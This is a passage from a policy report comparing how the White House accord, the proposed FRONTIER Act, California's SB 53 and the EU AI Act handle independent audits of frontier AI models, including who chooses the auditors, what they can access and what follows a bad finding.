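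For more common harms, governments could repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI. A city could randomly choose half the vendors of hiring software, assign and pay their auditors, and have a second auditor recalculate some of the results. It could then compare interviews and job offers at employers that use each vendor's software. Unlike the Gujarat trial, a large enough study could also apply only one of the changes to some vendors, to find out which changes matter.

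## Do current laws and agreements meet the conditions for audits to work?

Current laws and agreements only partly meet the conditions. In other industries, audits worked best when companies didn't choose or pay their auditors, someone checked the auditors' work, the standard was measurable, and bad results led to penalties and return visits. As of early December 2026, the main American agreement on auditing frontier models is voluntary. California makes companies disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require an audit. The European Union lets companies pick their evaluators, though its regulator can also test models itself. The most detailed audit rules are in a US bill, the FRONTIER Act, that Congress has not passed.

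### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets out four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

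The accord covers reporting and remediation, which many audit schemes leave out, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. If a board committee ignored a bad report, the accord would give nobody outside the company the power to make the committee act.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

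Awkwardly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, with no work done and no agreement on what the auditor will check.

The auditor might also help write the standards and then judge the company against them. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai warns about this kind of conflict and points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict standards. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor with a similar commercial interest, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors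 from being undercut by careless ones. The cheap, unreliable audits in Gujarat support that argument.

The December deadline may change little for some companies. By mid-October, Anthropic was already working with the outside evaluators METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and Accenture (a consulting firm).

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of early September. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The slow progress fits the RAND panel's doubts about federal action.

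The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) proposes two kinds of audit. The first would apply to developers that, over three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year, a third party would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. The company would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

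Auditors would have access to all the records, systems and staff they reasonably needed, though the company could make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a redacted version and describe and justify each redaction. A company that broke its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

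Under the revenue test, a company that spent $5 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not need an audit, however dangerous its model was.

The second kind would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough, not only whether the company followed the framework. It would report at least every six months and cover models the company used only internally.

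Suppose a verifier finds that a company's safeguards don't stop experts from getting help with a biological weapon. It sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't withhold it. The company has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish the verifier's report with any permitted redactions. Researchers would no longer have to search blog posts, as the Belfer Center's team did, for signs that a company had responded.

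The bill requires the company to respond to the verifier's recommendations but doesn't directly require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary would write the rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the scheme's strength would depend heavily on those rules.

The bill is stricter about emergencies. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, internal use or release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

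Officials could also check the verifiers. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings or see whether a company had made the promised repairs. These assessments resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat, but engineers there rechecked a fixed share of readings, while the Under Secretary would not have to recheck any. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act on its advice.

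Two other provisions weaken the verifiers' incentives to be rigorous. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, but each developer would pick its own verifier and could look for a lenient one. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity might attract firms that would otherwise fear being bankrupted by one mistake, but it removes a reason to be careful.

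It is also hard to measure whether a company meets the standard. A company passes if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to save 50 lives a year through medical research, and estimates a one-in-1,000 chance each year that it contributes to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives a year, so the company passes. If the true chance is one in 100, the expected loss is 100 lives a year and the company should fail. No existing test can reliably distinguish these probabilities, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts.

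### California and other states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an independent audit, so a company could apparently comply by reporting little or no outside involvement.

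California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but a company can easily comply with a vague one. Without an auditor, the state may also struggle to find out whether a company followed its framework. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, which gives the state another source of information.

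*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and colleagues, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues advise California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state must decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.

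SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reports, and Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets of this provision. Companies would face one set of rules instead of several, but states could no longer fill gaps in the federal audits or try out stricter ones. The bill would preserve general laws and rules on how organisations use AI, so it would probably not affect New York City's bias audits.

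### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 are ten times as high. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't require an outsider to do the testing.

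A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance another way. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to give them adequate access, time and resources. The two main exceptions to using outside evaluators are when a company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company searched early but couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

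Signatories decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, and report their reasoning and results to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Act's main advantage is that Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, rather than rely on evaluators chosen by the company. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require safeguards or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act doesn't set a schedule for these evaluations, so a model could be on the market for years without one.

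### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who chooses and pays the assessor? | What access is guaranteed? | What is the standard? | Who sees the result? | What must follow a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | No specific terms | Whether the company's controls work; internal standards due in January | A board committee | The committee should ensure repairs; no penalty |
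| SB 53 (in force) | No audit required; the company arranges any outside evaluation | None for evaluators | The company's own framework | The public sees the framework and release reports; the state gets incident reports | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the company broke the law or its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | The company; fee can't depend on the result | Records, systems and staff, with security limits | The company's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Officials and, with redactions, the public | Daily penalties for breaking the framework |
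| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (bill) | The company, from a licensed pool | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Officials and, with redactions, the public | A written reply within 14 days; possible suspension if the risk is imminent |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (Act in force, Code voluntary) | The company; the Commission for official evaluations | Adequate access under the Code; the Commission can demand more | The Act's duties, with risk limits set by the company | The AI Office; summaries for the public in some cases | The Commission can require changes, order a recall or impose a fine |

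In every scheme in the table except the Commission's own evaluations, the company chooses its assessor. A modest change to the FRONTIER Act would fix this. The bill already requires developers to pay registration fees, so the Under Secretary could also collect the cost of verification and assign a verifier from the licensed pool.

### Support for compulsory audits

Some of the companies that would be audited support mandatory outside scrutiny. OpenAI favours required independent audits, and Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. Their support makes a law more likely to pass, but a large company may also prefer rules that it can easily afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. The kind of audit the companies would accept matters more, especially whether they would let someone else choose the auditor.

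The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as a mandate that seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The FRONTIER Act is also narrow. It covers single incidents that seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave harmful advice to thousands of people separately.

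### Cost, a shortage of auditors and ageing rules

The direct cost of an audit is a weak objection for the largest developers. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold would spend an average of about $333 million a year on AI. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their second level to cost at least $1 million, and $1 million would add 0.3% to that spending. Staff time and delayed releases could cost much more. Cost is also a bigger problem for smaller developers if customers start to expect audits from everyone. Desai argues that expectations should match the risks, because smaller firms can't take part in a process they can't afford.

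A shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve with money. METR's eleven-week assessment of AI research at Anthropic covered only one question, and repeating it twice a year at six companies would take about seven full-time specialists. An assessment that also covered biological weapons, hacking, security and company governance would need many more people, and AI companies compete to hire them.

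The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, so an accounting firm could hold the licence and hire experts in biology or hacking. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were. The largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with spare capacity got its licence. But this timetable would be slow. If the rules took six months and the first licence another three, the first report might not be due until more than two years after the bill became law.

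AI could change a lot in that time. Krywko reports that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly for this reason. Under the bill, verifiers would propose their own tests and explain how they would keep them up to date, rather than follow detailed technical standards written into law. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods became obsolete.

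That is more flexible than a fixed list of tests, but someone still has to decide which methods are good enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend is still very hard, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. A licence would show that officials had accepted a verifier's methods, but not that those methods detect dangerous models.

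The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with half that much computing power, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could require an audit of it.
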